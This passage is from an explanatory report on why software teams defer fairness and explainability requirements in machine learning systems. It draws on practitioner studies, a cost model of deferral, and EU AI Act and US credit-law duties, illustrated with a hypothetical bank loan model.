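- **Fairness as negotiable (6 participants).** These practitioners usually deal with performance and delivery first. They may ask the customer for more time to work on fairness, or deliver on schedule and tell the customer or a supervisor which fairness problems remain.
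- **Fairness excluded from the decision (16 participants).** These practitioners concentrate on performance, usability or the deadline and address fairness only if the client explicitly requires it.

The negotiable approach can mean knowingly postponing fairness work, at least when the team tells the customer about the remaining problems. The excluded group is harder to interpret because it includes both teams that never considered fairness and teams that considered it and dropped it. For example, one data science manager's team discussed fairness when planning its work, recorded it in Jira and broke down the model's results by gender, age and region. He also used several formal fairness measures. The researchers still placed him among the 16 because deadlines came first. He told them that "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement, it would be deprioritized".

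The researchers then asked participants whether they would first work on fairness or complete missing functions. Sixteen would complete the functions first, and one of them called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Five put fairness first or gave the two equal weight, three neglected fairness, and two decided case by case.

Sixteen out of 26 is a majority, but if the participants were a random sample, the share among all practitioners could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Boufaied and colleagues found no meaningful differences between roles, levels of seniority or regions, and suggest that the problem affects the whole industry. Their sample is too small to support this. Only three participants had six to nine years of experience and only three had ten or more, so the study could easily have missed a large difference between junior and senior staff.

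The survey by Ferrara and colleagues supports this, even though all 117 respondents in its analysis said they had worked on projects where fairness mattered. It asked them to compare fairness with usability, reliability, speed, accuracy, security and maintainability in 16 fields. In most fields, the most common answer placed fairness below the other qualities. In medicine, respondents considered fairness much less important than most of the other qualities. Results were similar in economics and finance, the area of the loan example.

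Those rankings come from few people. Respondents answered only for areas they felt confident about, which left 14 for medicine and the natural sciences and 17 for economics, law and politics. The paper reports only the most common answer to each comparison, so it does not show how divided the respondents were. The survey also cannot show how often teams drop a fairness requirement, because a practitioner may consider accuracy more important than fairness and still test both.

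Voria, Sellitto and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers’ Perspective*, come closer to measuring what teams do. They asked 155 practitioners about 28 practices from their earlier catalogue, such as balancing data and adjusting a model's results. Respondents considered all the practices relevant, but said they applied them with only average frequency. The researchers were interested in practices people were willing to adopt as well as those they had adopted, so the answers may overstate actual use.

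The agreement between studies is more persuasive than any single percentage. Boufaied and colleagues cite six earlier studies, including the one by Ferrara and colleagues, that also found fairness to be secondary to a project's main goals. But people who volunteer for a study of fairness are probably more interested in it than the average practitioner, and most of these studies rely on what participants say about their own work.

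### What the code contains

Researchers can check a project's code for fairness tools instead of relying on what team members remember or choose to say. Foalem and colleagues examined 85 GitHub projects that each used at least one of 20 libraries, or packages of ready-made code, for responsible machine learning. They started with 215 code repositories that imported such a library, and removed tutorials, student assignments and projects with little activity.

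Across the 85 projects they counted 5,733 calls to these libraries, meaning places where a project's code runs one of their functions. Fairness accounted for 2.1% of the calls, a figure that makes it look almost absent. But privacy accounted for 89.3%, and privacy libraries generate far more calls per project:

| | Projects | Calls | Calls per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 26 | 5,120 | 197 |
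| Transparency and explainability | 47 | 439 | 9 |
| Fairness | 14 | 118 | 8 |
| Security and safety | 3 | 55 | 18 |

Fourteen of the 85 projects, or 16%, used a fairness library, and they called it about as often as other projects called an explainability library. Only five projects used libraries for more than one of the four purposes, so a project that used a fairness library was unlikely to use an explainability library too.

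The 16% is too high as an estimate for machine learning projects in general, because the researchers selected projects that used responsible AI libraries. But it may be too low in another respect, because the bank's team could calculate each group's true positive rate in a few lines of its own code, which the study would not count. The study also covered only public projects, and a bank's lending software is normally private.

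The study found no fairness measures in a sample of 340 logging statements from the projects. Of these statements, 73% recorded general information such as debugging messages, 14% recorded training settings and 5% recorded measures of performance. Fairness measures probably make up less than 1% of all the projects' logging statements. The finding is narrower than it appears, because only 14 of the projects used fairness libraries, and a team might save its test results in a report instead of a log.

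If a project has no fairness test, its code cannot show whether the team never thought of one or planned one and ran out of time. Foalem and colleagues also emailed 2,735 contributors to the projects, but only 22 replied, and 12 described whether their logging supported responsible AI. Some of the 12 did not understand how it could, others knew about the principles but did little to monitor them, and one said his team intended to improve its logging soon. The last answer is an example of knowingly postponing the work, but too few people replied to estimate how common this is.

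### Where teams give these requirements priority

Explainability gets more attention than fairness in several of these studies. In the survey by Alves and colleagues, 38% of respondents named it among the critical non-functional requirements in their projects, close to model reliability (43%) and whole-system performance (41%), above usability (30%), and well below data quality (70%). In describing the results, the researchers highlight these five qualities but not fairness or transparency. They add that the importance of explainability agrees with earlier research by Habibullah and colleagues and with interviews of four data scientists.

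The GitHub projects fit this pattern, with 47 using explainability libraries and 14 using fairness libraries. However, explainability libraries help developers find faults in their own models. One participant interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues used SHAP and LIME and said her model's accuracy had improved. A team can therefore regard explainability as critical and use it every day without ever telling a refused applicant the reason. The survey questions did not cover whom the explanations were for, or whether anyone had written a requirement for them.

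Some practitioners do prioritize fairness. Ferrara and colleagues' respondents considered it more important than accuracy, speed, usability and maintainability in law, and more important than speed and usability in politics. The four interview participants who treated fairness as a core value included a consultant in marketing and real estate who reported being willing to extend a deadline if fairness could not be guaranteed. Because only 26 people were interviewed, the share of practitioners who treat fairness this way could be anywhere from 4% to 35%.

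The evidence on tools is harder to reconcile. At least 60% of Ferrara and colleagues' respondents reported some experience with each of five fairness tools, and more than 75% thought that work on fairness was worthwhile at every stage of a project. In Boufaied and colleagues' interviews, 11 of 26 participants had no technique for promoting fairness. The results differ partly because Ferrara and colleagues kept only people with experience of fairness, while Boufaied and colleagues did not select for it. Payment may also have contributed, since Ferrara and colleagues paid respondents $3.88 and asked people without relevant experience not to take part, which gave respondents a reason to overstate theirs. The researchers added attention checks and removed ten sets of answers that looked unreliable, some probably written by a chatbot, but could not confirm that respondents had used a particular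 tool.

### Following the requirements over time

Alves and colleagues collected their answers in 2022 and Ferrara and colleagues in 2023. All of the surveys and interview studies capture a single moment, so they cannot show whether a team that postpones fairness work later returns to it. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024), a fuller report on the same 188 responses that Alves and colleagues analysed, gives a reason for doubt. It reports that many models in use are not monitored at all. If the bank postponed its fairness test and did not monitor the model, nothing in its daily work would remind anyone to run the test.

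The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures transparency by company, not by individual project. It scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products, on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Its third edition, described in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

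Changes in method explain part of this rise and fall. In 2023 the researchers scored only what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average. In 2025 they revised the indicators and added companies, including the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. They also had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13 companies.

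The new companies cannot account for the whole decline. Six companies scored lower in 2025 than in 2024:

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

They lost 15.5 points on average, close to the fall in the overall average. Because the indicators changed, some of these companies may have lost points without withdrawing any information. Effort also matters, since companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Mistral was one of the six companies for which the researchers had to collect the information.

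The scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, so a high score was achievable. Companies usually disclosed evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks. They disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used the models after release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Outsiders need this information to judge the results, because a model that has already seen the test questions can score well without being able to answer new ones.

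When a company does not disclose something, readers usually cannot tell whether it forgot or decided against it. The exception is information that a company published one year and left out the next. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score of 66 was one of the highest. The company had evidently considered these disclosures before it stopped making them, but the index does not show why it stopped.

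Researchers could study fairness requirements in a similar way by recording every fairness task that a group of teams adds to its list of future work, then checking a year later which tasks they had completed, postponed again or deleted. None of the surveys or interviews did this, so they don't show, for example, whether the teams that told customers about unresolved fairness problems ever fixed them.

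## Why teams put these requirements off

Teams defer a requirement when they leave it until after release or until a later version. They may decide this openly or may just never schedule the work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give work on fairness, transparency and related concerns a lower priority than other development.

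The causes below are plausible and widely reported, but the studies do not establish how much each one contributes. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of the evidence consists of practitioners' own explanations, and practitioners may find it easier to blame a deadline than to admit a lack of interest.

### Nobody owns the requirement

Early work on fairness often depended on volunteers. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them held in late 2019. One person recalled being asked "Whose job is this?" after raising the subject at work. Eleven of the 26 did the work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. If the only volunteer on a team building a loan model changes jobs, nobody may remember that the model needs a fairness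 test.

Companies have since hired specialists, but that does not by itself make anyone responsible for the requirement. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. One had worked on a team that had its own managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to search the company for products to work on. The product teams that agreed to cooperate were often ones whose members already cared about fairness.

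Engineers and ethics specialists often assume that the product manager decides what to release. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs about generative AI. They found that the managers saw themselves as upholding standards set by senior leaders, not as making release decisions independently. An engineer may therefore wait for the product manager while the product manager waits for senior leadership. Managers could take low-effort steps on their own, such as reviewing their team's work, but they needed the company's backing to run an audit or delay a release.

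Smith and colleagues report that committed leaders and written principles made some responsible practices up to fourteen times more likely. They used logistic regression, which measures changes in odds. If fourteen is an odds ratio and 10% of managers follow a practice without such support, about 61% would follow it with support, or six times as many. Companies with committed leaders may also have larger budgets and stronger legal departments, which may explain part of the difference.

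### The requirement has no agreed measure

Work is hard to defend if nobody can measure its results. Holstein and colleagues surveyed 267 practitioners and asked 26% of them whether their team had fairness measures or automated fairness tests. Of those asked, 23% (about 16 people) said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had fairness measures, and 20% (about 14 people) said the same of automated tests. In the whole sample, 36% said their team did not prioritise fairness at all.

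Product teams already measure success by things such as clicks, new customers and revenue. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had some difficulty expressing their work in those terms. A participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* described the same difficulty in persuading product teams, since an ethics specialist can rarely promise to "contribute 20% to our main goal metric" by the end of a quarter.

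Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness, but there is no agreement on which to use. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then chose some to justify the model. Someone who did this with the original loan model could report its nearly equal precision and leave out its 15-point gap in true positive rates.

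Teams may agree on a fairness measure and still not act on it. One company in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues built a fairness measure into the platform its engineers used to compare versions of a product. A participant said that getting people to act on the measure was a separate problem from getting it included.

### The customer did not ask

Boufaied and colleagues found that practitioners often give fairness a low priority. A team may have little reason to raise it when no customer asks for it. Deng and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which explainability work gained support inside companies once customers showed they wanted it.

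However, the customer is often not the person the system affects. If a software company sells the loan model to the bank, the bank is the customer, and refused applicants have no say in the contract. Some users may even object to a fairer product. A web search team that worked with Holstein and colleagues found that searches for "CEO" returned mostly pictures of white men. When the team tested ways to change this, many users thought it was unethical for the company to manipulate the results.

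Small groups have a further disadvantage because companies often judge a project by the number of users it reaches. Suppose group B supplied only 20 of every 1,000 loan applicants. At the original error rates, the model would wrongly refuse two or three of them, too few to noticeably change any total the bank reports. It would still wrongly refuse repayers in group B at four times the rate of those in group A.

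### Data on protected attributes is missing

Some teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed lacked data on individuals' protected attributes and tried to use information about regions or organisations instead, but gave up for lack of time. A team working on automated hiring built a tool that guessed sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but it was unreliable and the team decided not to use it.

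Missing data does not fully explain why teams put off fairness work. In the survey, 65% of respondents said their teams had some control over what data they collected, but only 58% of this group said they considered fairness when collecting or selecting it. Teams can also find substitutes for missing data. Ahlawat and colleagues describe a social media company whose ethics team, lacking demographic data, measured how much individual users' experiences differed. Reducing that difference would probably help disadvantaged groups, although the measure could not confirm it. Missing data therefore makes early work harder, and reluctant teams can use it to justify waiting.

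### Deadlines reward visible features

Product teams usually work towards goals two weeks to three months away, according to Ahlawat and colleagues. A fairness project may take longer and produce nothing that customers would notice, so the team is likely to keep postponing it unless it is one of their formal goals.

Short deadlines also affect how teams repair known problems. Participants described quick fixes that hid a fault without correcting the data or model behind it. One company introduced a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems. Several participants described a policy of releasing a product and then reviewing how people used it. This can be reasonable when nobody can foresee every use, but two participants said people inside the company already knew about some of the faults that made the news after a release.

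Start-ups have fewer resources. Deng and colleagues cite research in which people at small companies knew that testing for bias was important but had little time for it because their company was trying to survive. Larger companies have more staff, but their engineers tend to work on the main product first.

Competition between the largest companies may shorten deadlines further. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) examined public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that ethics reviews faced shorter timelines and often had only advisory power. The evidence is weak because he coded the documents alone, conducted no interviews, and chose companies known for both competitive pressure and disputes over governance. He included no companies under less pressure for comparison, so the study cannot separate the effect of competition from the effects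 of size or management.

### Reviewers advise but cannot stop a release

*Minimum Viable Ethics* describes an applied scientist who joined a major product launch and was told, "You have 3 months before we ship." The scientist was expected to do as much as possible in that time, whatever the findings. In another case, an ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team followed the advice for other parts of the system but kept the disputed function, which it considered a selling point.

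Some companies do require reviews in which senior leaders question the test results and the product team must make essential changes before release. But the scientist who had three months worked at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. A mandatory review guarantees that someone examines the product, but not that they can stop it.

Rakova and colleagues raised the problem at a workshop on responsible AI, where several groups recommended a veto that nobody could overrule. The case against a veto is that reviewers see a product's risks more clearly than its benefits. The scientist quoted above thought product managers should make the final decision, because they also have to consider usefulness and cost. The bank's requirement is a compromise. The head of credit risk, who is responsible for all lending, approves the limits in advance, and a model that exceeds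 them cannot be released. The reviewer then only has to show that the model failed the test, not win an argument in the last week.

### How a schedule squeezes a requirement out

Suppose the bank gives its team twelve weeks: three to prepare data, four to train the model, three to connect it to the application form and two for final tests. The plan might treat four requirements as follows:

| Requirement | Task in the plan | Test | Release criterion |
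|---|---|---|---|
| Score every application | Weeks 4 to 7 | Run all test records | No missing scores |
| Be accurate | Weeks 4 to 7 | Compare decisions with recorded outcomes | At least 85% correct |
| Answer within two seconds | Weeks 8 to 10 | Time 1,000 requests | 99% within the limit |
| Treat applicants fairly | None | None | None |

The loan records arrive two weeks late. If any of the first three requirements slips, someone will report the delay, a test will fail and a release criterion will hold up the release. The team therefore protects those three and makes up the time elsewhere. Nobody has to decide against fairness, because it isn't on any meeting's agenda. In week 12 the model passes with 87.0% accuracy, and the bank releases it with the 15-point gap.

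Remembering the requirement in week 11 would not help much. The bank's full test includes the random sample of loans to people the model would refuse, and the bank would have had to start making those loans more than a year earlier. With one week left, the team can adjust the cut-offs using its existing records, but it cannot collect better ones. One ethics professional whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed concentrated on changes that were still possible at the very end of a project, instead of recommending new data, because product teams usually didn't think about responsible AI until then.

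After the release, the team has to weigh the fairness work against new features in the next quarter's plan. The work still has no task, test or criterion, so the team can put it off again. The team could prevent this by filling in the last row of the table before the project starts, but that takes money and time.

### Deferral as a calculation

Software engineers use the term technical debt for future work created by choosing a quicker solution now. A paper by de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and colleagues (2024), *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt*, applies the idea to decisions that bring short-term benefits but make later changes costly or impractical, and that harm society as a result. Borrowing can be sensible if the eventual repayment is small or unlikely. Whether deferral pays for the company depends on five quantities, shown here with purely illustrative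 values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Cost of doing the work early | €100,000 |
| *a* | Probability that the company abandons the project before release | 0.5 |
| *p* | Probability that a system released without the work will need repair | 0.1 |
| *d* | Discount factor: the present value of €1 spent at the time of the repair | 0.8 |
| *R* | Cost of the later repair | €1.5 million |

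The company pays for the repair only if it releases the system and the system then needs repair. The expected cost of waiting, in today's money, is (1 − a) × p × d × R. A company that considers only its own costs will defer if

c > (1 − a) × p × d × R.

With these values, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × €1.5 million = €60,000. Early work costs €100,000, so the company saves €40,000 on average by waiting, even though the repair would cost fifteen times as much as the early work.

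The company's calculation omits harm to other people. Suppose that whenever the system needs repair, it has also done €2 million of harm to outsiders, such as creditworthy applicants who had to borrow elsewhere at higher rates. The expected cost of waiting becomes 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × €3.5 million = €140,000. Waiting then costs more than doing the work early, but the company does not pay the extra €80,000, so it has no financial reason to count it.

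Even this may understate the harm, because a fault can hurt people even if nobody makes the company repair it. In the loan example, the original model wrongly refuses 120 applicants in group B who would have repaid, whether or not anyone notices. A refused applicant cannot see the gap, so *p* may be low while harm is almost certain. If the illustrative harm followed 30% of releases instead of 10%, its expected cost would be €240,000, and the total would be €300,000.

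The person who decides may also face different costs from the company. If the project were certain to be released, the expected repair cost would be €120,000, so the company should spend the €100,000 to do the work early. But a product manager with a 50% chance of changing jobs before the repair might count only €60,000 of the repair cost, while the full €100,000 comes out of this quarter's budget. Giving someone lasting responsibility for the requirement would bring the manager's calculation closer to the company's.

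### Where the calculation fails

Teams rarely know *p*. With the other values unchanged, the expected repair cost is €12,000 if *p* is 2% and €240,000 if it is 40%. Deferring costs less on average only when *p* is below one in six, so a team that guesses 10% when the true value is 20% will defer when it should not, and it may never discover the mistake.

Surveys give only a rough estimate of *p*. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 21% of respondents said their teams had tried to address fairness problems found in their products. Using 21% for *p* would raise the expected repair cost to €126,000, which would make early work worthwhile. But the respondents were volunteers, and each may have been describing several products. The most common repair was to collect more training data, which would often cost far less than €1.5 million. Small repairs are probably more common than large ones,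 so combining the frequency of small repairs with the cost of large ones would overstate the expected cost.

The formula also assumes that early work prevents the later repair, but early requirements can be wrong because a team may not yet know whom its system will disadvantage. A technical director whom Holstein and colleagues interviewed thought that fairness tests of essay-marking software might need to compare native and non-native speakers, as well as the usual categories such as ethnicity and gender. A team that had tested only the usual categories could still face an expensive repair. If early work prevents only half of the repairs and half of the harm, it saves €70,000 of the €140,000, and deferral is cheaper even counting the harm to outsiders.

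Deferral makes most sense for a prototype. If nine prototypes in ten never reach release, the expected repair cost is only €12,000. That cost rises as release becomes more likely, and with these figures deferring is no longer worthwhile once the chance of abandonment falls below one in six. The danger is that nobody repeats the calculation. One practitioner told Rakova and colleagues that the team often built prototypes meant only for particular regions, and had to step in to make that clear.

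A company can also do part of the work early and leave the rest until later. Suppose that spending €10,000 at the start on choosing a measure and keeping the right records would reduce the later repair from €1.5 million to €1 million. This would save €20,000 on average, so it would be worth doing even if the remaining €90,000 of work waits. For the bank, the early part should include the random sample of loans, because it would have to wait a year for the outcomes however much it spent.

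The calculation applies only to teams that know they are postponing something. A team that has never thought of fairness is not weighing *c* against *R*, so better estimates would not change its behaviour. It needs somebody to raise the question, which is again a problem of ownership.

### Whether AI-written code makes early work cheap

Coding tools based on language models can write a fairness test quickly, which reduces *c* by an amount that depends on how much of the cost is programming. Suppose that €20,000 of the €100,000 pays for programming and the rest for choosing limits, collecting data and reviewing results. If AI reduced the programming cost by 90%, *c* would fall to €82,000, still above the €60,000 expected cost of waiting. Later repairs would also be cheaper, and if *R* fell by a fifth, the expected cost of waiting would fall to €48,000.

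In the loan example, AI could speed up the programming, but it would not shorten the year of waiting for outcomes or reduce the loss on the random sample from group B. About 12 of the sampled loans would be repaid and 36 would go bad. At 1 unit earned per repaid loan and 4 lost per default, the bank would lose 132 units on the sample, compared with a profit of 840 units on all 2,000 applicants. If AI cut the twelve-week project to four weeks, a test that needs a year of data would look even more out of proportion to the schedule.

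Cheaper programming could also raise *a* if companies respond by starting more prototypes and abandoning a larger share of them. At a = 0.7, the expected repair cost falls from €60,000 to €36,000, so deferring the requirements saves money more often. If the number of prototypes grew quickly enough, many more systems would still end up in use, so sensible decisions about individual projects could add up to more untested products.

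AI is likely to help most with testing systems that write text. The bank's chatbot test uses invented customers, so a language model can produce the 1,100 pairs of questions, send them and count the differences without waiting for anyone to repay a loan. People would still have to decide which differences matter. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which practitioners struggled to define a fair output for generative systems, partly because the range of possible answers is so large. For the chatbot, deciding which differences matter could become the main part of *c*.

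## Whether legal duties change what teams do

Of the 26 practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed, 16 dealt with fairness only if a client explicitly required it. A law can require it of every team, including those whose clients would never ask. How much a law changes what teams do depends on what it demands, when it takes effect, which systems it covers and whether anybody checks compliance. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its main duties, and a US federal regulator dropped one of its own.

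### What the AI Act asks a team to produce

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan and software that sorts job applications as examples. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into use, from the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both.

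| Duty | Who has it | What the team must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | Provider | A record of where the data came from and what they are assumed to measure, a search for biases, measures against them, and a list of gaps |
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | A system that records events automatically for as long as it is in use |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Provider | Instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups |
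| Notice (Article 26) | Deployer | A message telling people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Deployer | Reasons for a person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects |

Article 10 comes closest to a fairness requirement. As worded in the European Commission's *Article 10*, it requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them. They must also identify gaps in the data and how to address them. The loan team would at least have to write down that its records lack the outcomes of refused applicants.

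However, Article 10 does not name a fairness measure or set a limit. A team could report the loan model's nearly equal precision, call its measures appropriate and leave a regulator to argue otherwise. The article also concerns the data sets, while the 15-point gap in true positive rates appears in the model's decisions. The bank's own requirement is much easier to fail because it sets a 5-point limit.

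The 2026 amendments make it easier to look for bias. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends the permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, but this creates no obligation to look for bias. It also makes the permission available before the duties begin, so that providers can prepare. Banks therefore have less reason than in 2025 to say that the law prevents them from testing their models by ethnicity.

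The Act's logging duty is looser than the bank's own requirement. The Act lists exactly what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Providers of other systems decide which events matter. Logs must be kept for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The bank requires five years because an applicant who complained a year after her refusal might otherwise find that the bank had deleted her entry.

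Article 86 gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that such explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Article 86 contains no such test, so a letter that named the applicant's high debts but not her short credit history might still comply.

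### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July 2026. It was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

| Rule | Original start | Present start |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, such as the bank's chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
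| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as loan scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 10, 12, 13 and 26. It does not cover the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in a later chapter. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) had told consumers in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) that this right would apply from 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not move that date. Enforcement of the rules already in force, including the bans on certain practices, began on the same day, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

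It is doubtful that anyone can use the right to an explanation yet. Article 86 covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the section that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The rule on existing systems is another obstacle, because it exempts operators of older high-risk systems, including deployers, from nearly the whole Act. On a literal reading, the right has been in force since August but covers no loan model now in use. A court could reject that reading on the ground that legislators chose not to postpone Article 86.

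Refused applicants in the EU have other rights in the meantime. The General Data Protection Regulation already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for loans. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for human intervention, an explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. The loan team must therefore meet this duty to explain a year before it must examine its data for bias.

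### Systems already in use

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems released before the new start dates only if their designs change significantly from those dates onward. The European Parliament and Council explain that the release date is that of the first unit of a given type and model, so later units of the same design can be sold without additional obligations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they change. If CNAF's welfare score counts as high-risk, it would have to comply by then, while a private bank's loan model could remain outside the Act indefinitely.

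Under this rule, a company can save money by leaving an unfair system unchanged. Suppose that retraining the loan model with rent payments, which predict repayment better in group B, would cost the bank €50,000, and that meeting all the Act's duties for the first time would cost €150,000. After 2 December 2027, a bank that leaves the model unchanged pays nothing, but one that retrains it may have to pay €200,000, three quarters of it to comply with a law that was meant to encourage such repairs.

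Much depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act's original recitals treat the term as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. An older system never had such an assessment, so its provider has no list of planned changes. Retraining on new kinds of data looks significant, but moving group B's cut-off might not be, although it changes who gets a loan more directly than many design changes would.

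The harm is limited partly because loan models drift. A bank that left its model unchanged for years would eventually lose money on it, and retraining the model would bring it under the Act. The rule also counts only changes made from the start date onwards, which gives banks a reason to finish repairs before December 2027. But the deadline also encourages companies to release new models before it, and a model released in November 2027 with no bias check would be exempt just like one from 2015.

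There is a reasonable case for exempting older systems, because their makers followed the law as it stood and some could not reconstruct how they collected their training data ten years ago. A narrower exemption could address that concern without penalising providers for improving their systems. For instance, the Act could let a provider correct a documented bias in an older system without triggering every other duty, as long as it published the results for each group before and after the correction.

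### The arguments over postponement

The main argument for waiting is that companies did not know exactly what compliance would involve. Providers that follow harmonised standards, which are detailed, officially recognised technical rules, are legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still under development.

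The European Parliament and Council add that member states were late in setting up the authorities that supervise the Act, and that keeping the old date risked a significant increase in costs. The recitals that justify the new dates give no figure for that increase, so it is hard to weigh against the benefits of starting on time. The argument about standards is easier to verify. A company that built its bias checks in early 2026 might have had to rebuild them once the standard appeared, which a small company could less easily afford.

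According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates and rejected a mechanism that would have made the start depend on the standards. Fixed dates give teams a deadline they can plan for and stop late standards from automatically delaying the law again. However, the duties could begin in December 2027 with some standards still missing.

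In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the postponement only gains the EU time, because the Act's demands on high-risk systems remain excessive. She calls the changes more cosmetic than real. If she is right, companies will face the same burden sixteen months later.

One argument for starting the duties sooner is that the delay exempts more systems under Article 111(2). Without the Omnibus, a loan model released in January 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. Now it is exempt until somebody significantly changes its design, which may never happen. The same exemption covers every stand-alone system released during the sixteen-month delay.

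Much of the preparation also does not depend on standards. A bank can record which data trained a model, and log a decision with the reasons sent to the applicant, without them. The bank's slowest step is its random sample of loans. To have a full year of outcomes on 2 December 2027, it must have made those loans by 2 December 2026. A bank that begins in January 2027 will still have the gap in its data at the deadline, despite the sixteen-month postponement.

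### Federal and state rules in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusals long before they used machine learning. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must send a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Telling her that she fell short of the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, which matches the limit in the bank's own requirement. The lender does not have to tell her what targets she would need to meet to be approved.

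The Apple Card case suggests that what a company explains can depend on what the law requires. Goldman Sachs had no duty to explain credit limits, and it gave its reasons to the regulator but not to the customers who complained. It therefore more likely kept silent because it had no duty to explain than because it lacked the technical means, although one company cannot establish a general effect.

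US federal policy on unequal outcomes has moved the other way. In April 2025 a presidential order told agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact rules low priority. In July 2026 a federal rule removing disparate impact from the credit regulation took effect, three days before the EU published its Omnibus. The ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected attribute remains. A lender whose model uses no protected attribute, and whose team never tests for unequal outcomes, now has less to fear from federal regulators than in 2024. That lender must still explain refusals, so the law now supports explainability more firmly than fairness.

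Some states, such as California, are more demanding. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that the state's regulators consider existing discrimination law fully applicable to automated hiring, and that legislators are working on further testing and transparency duties. State civil rights rules in force since October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. The rules don't require anti-bias testing, but they give employers a reason to do it by making testing, or the lack of it, relevant when an applicant brings a claim.

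PYMNTS also describes a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers that used the same hiring platform. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the platform had recommended all racial groups at equal rates. Discrimination law already applied to these employers, so a general prohibition evidently did not remove the disparities. The estimate treats equal selection rates as fair, and a different measure of fairness would give a different number.

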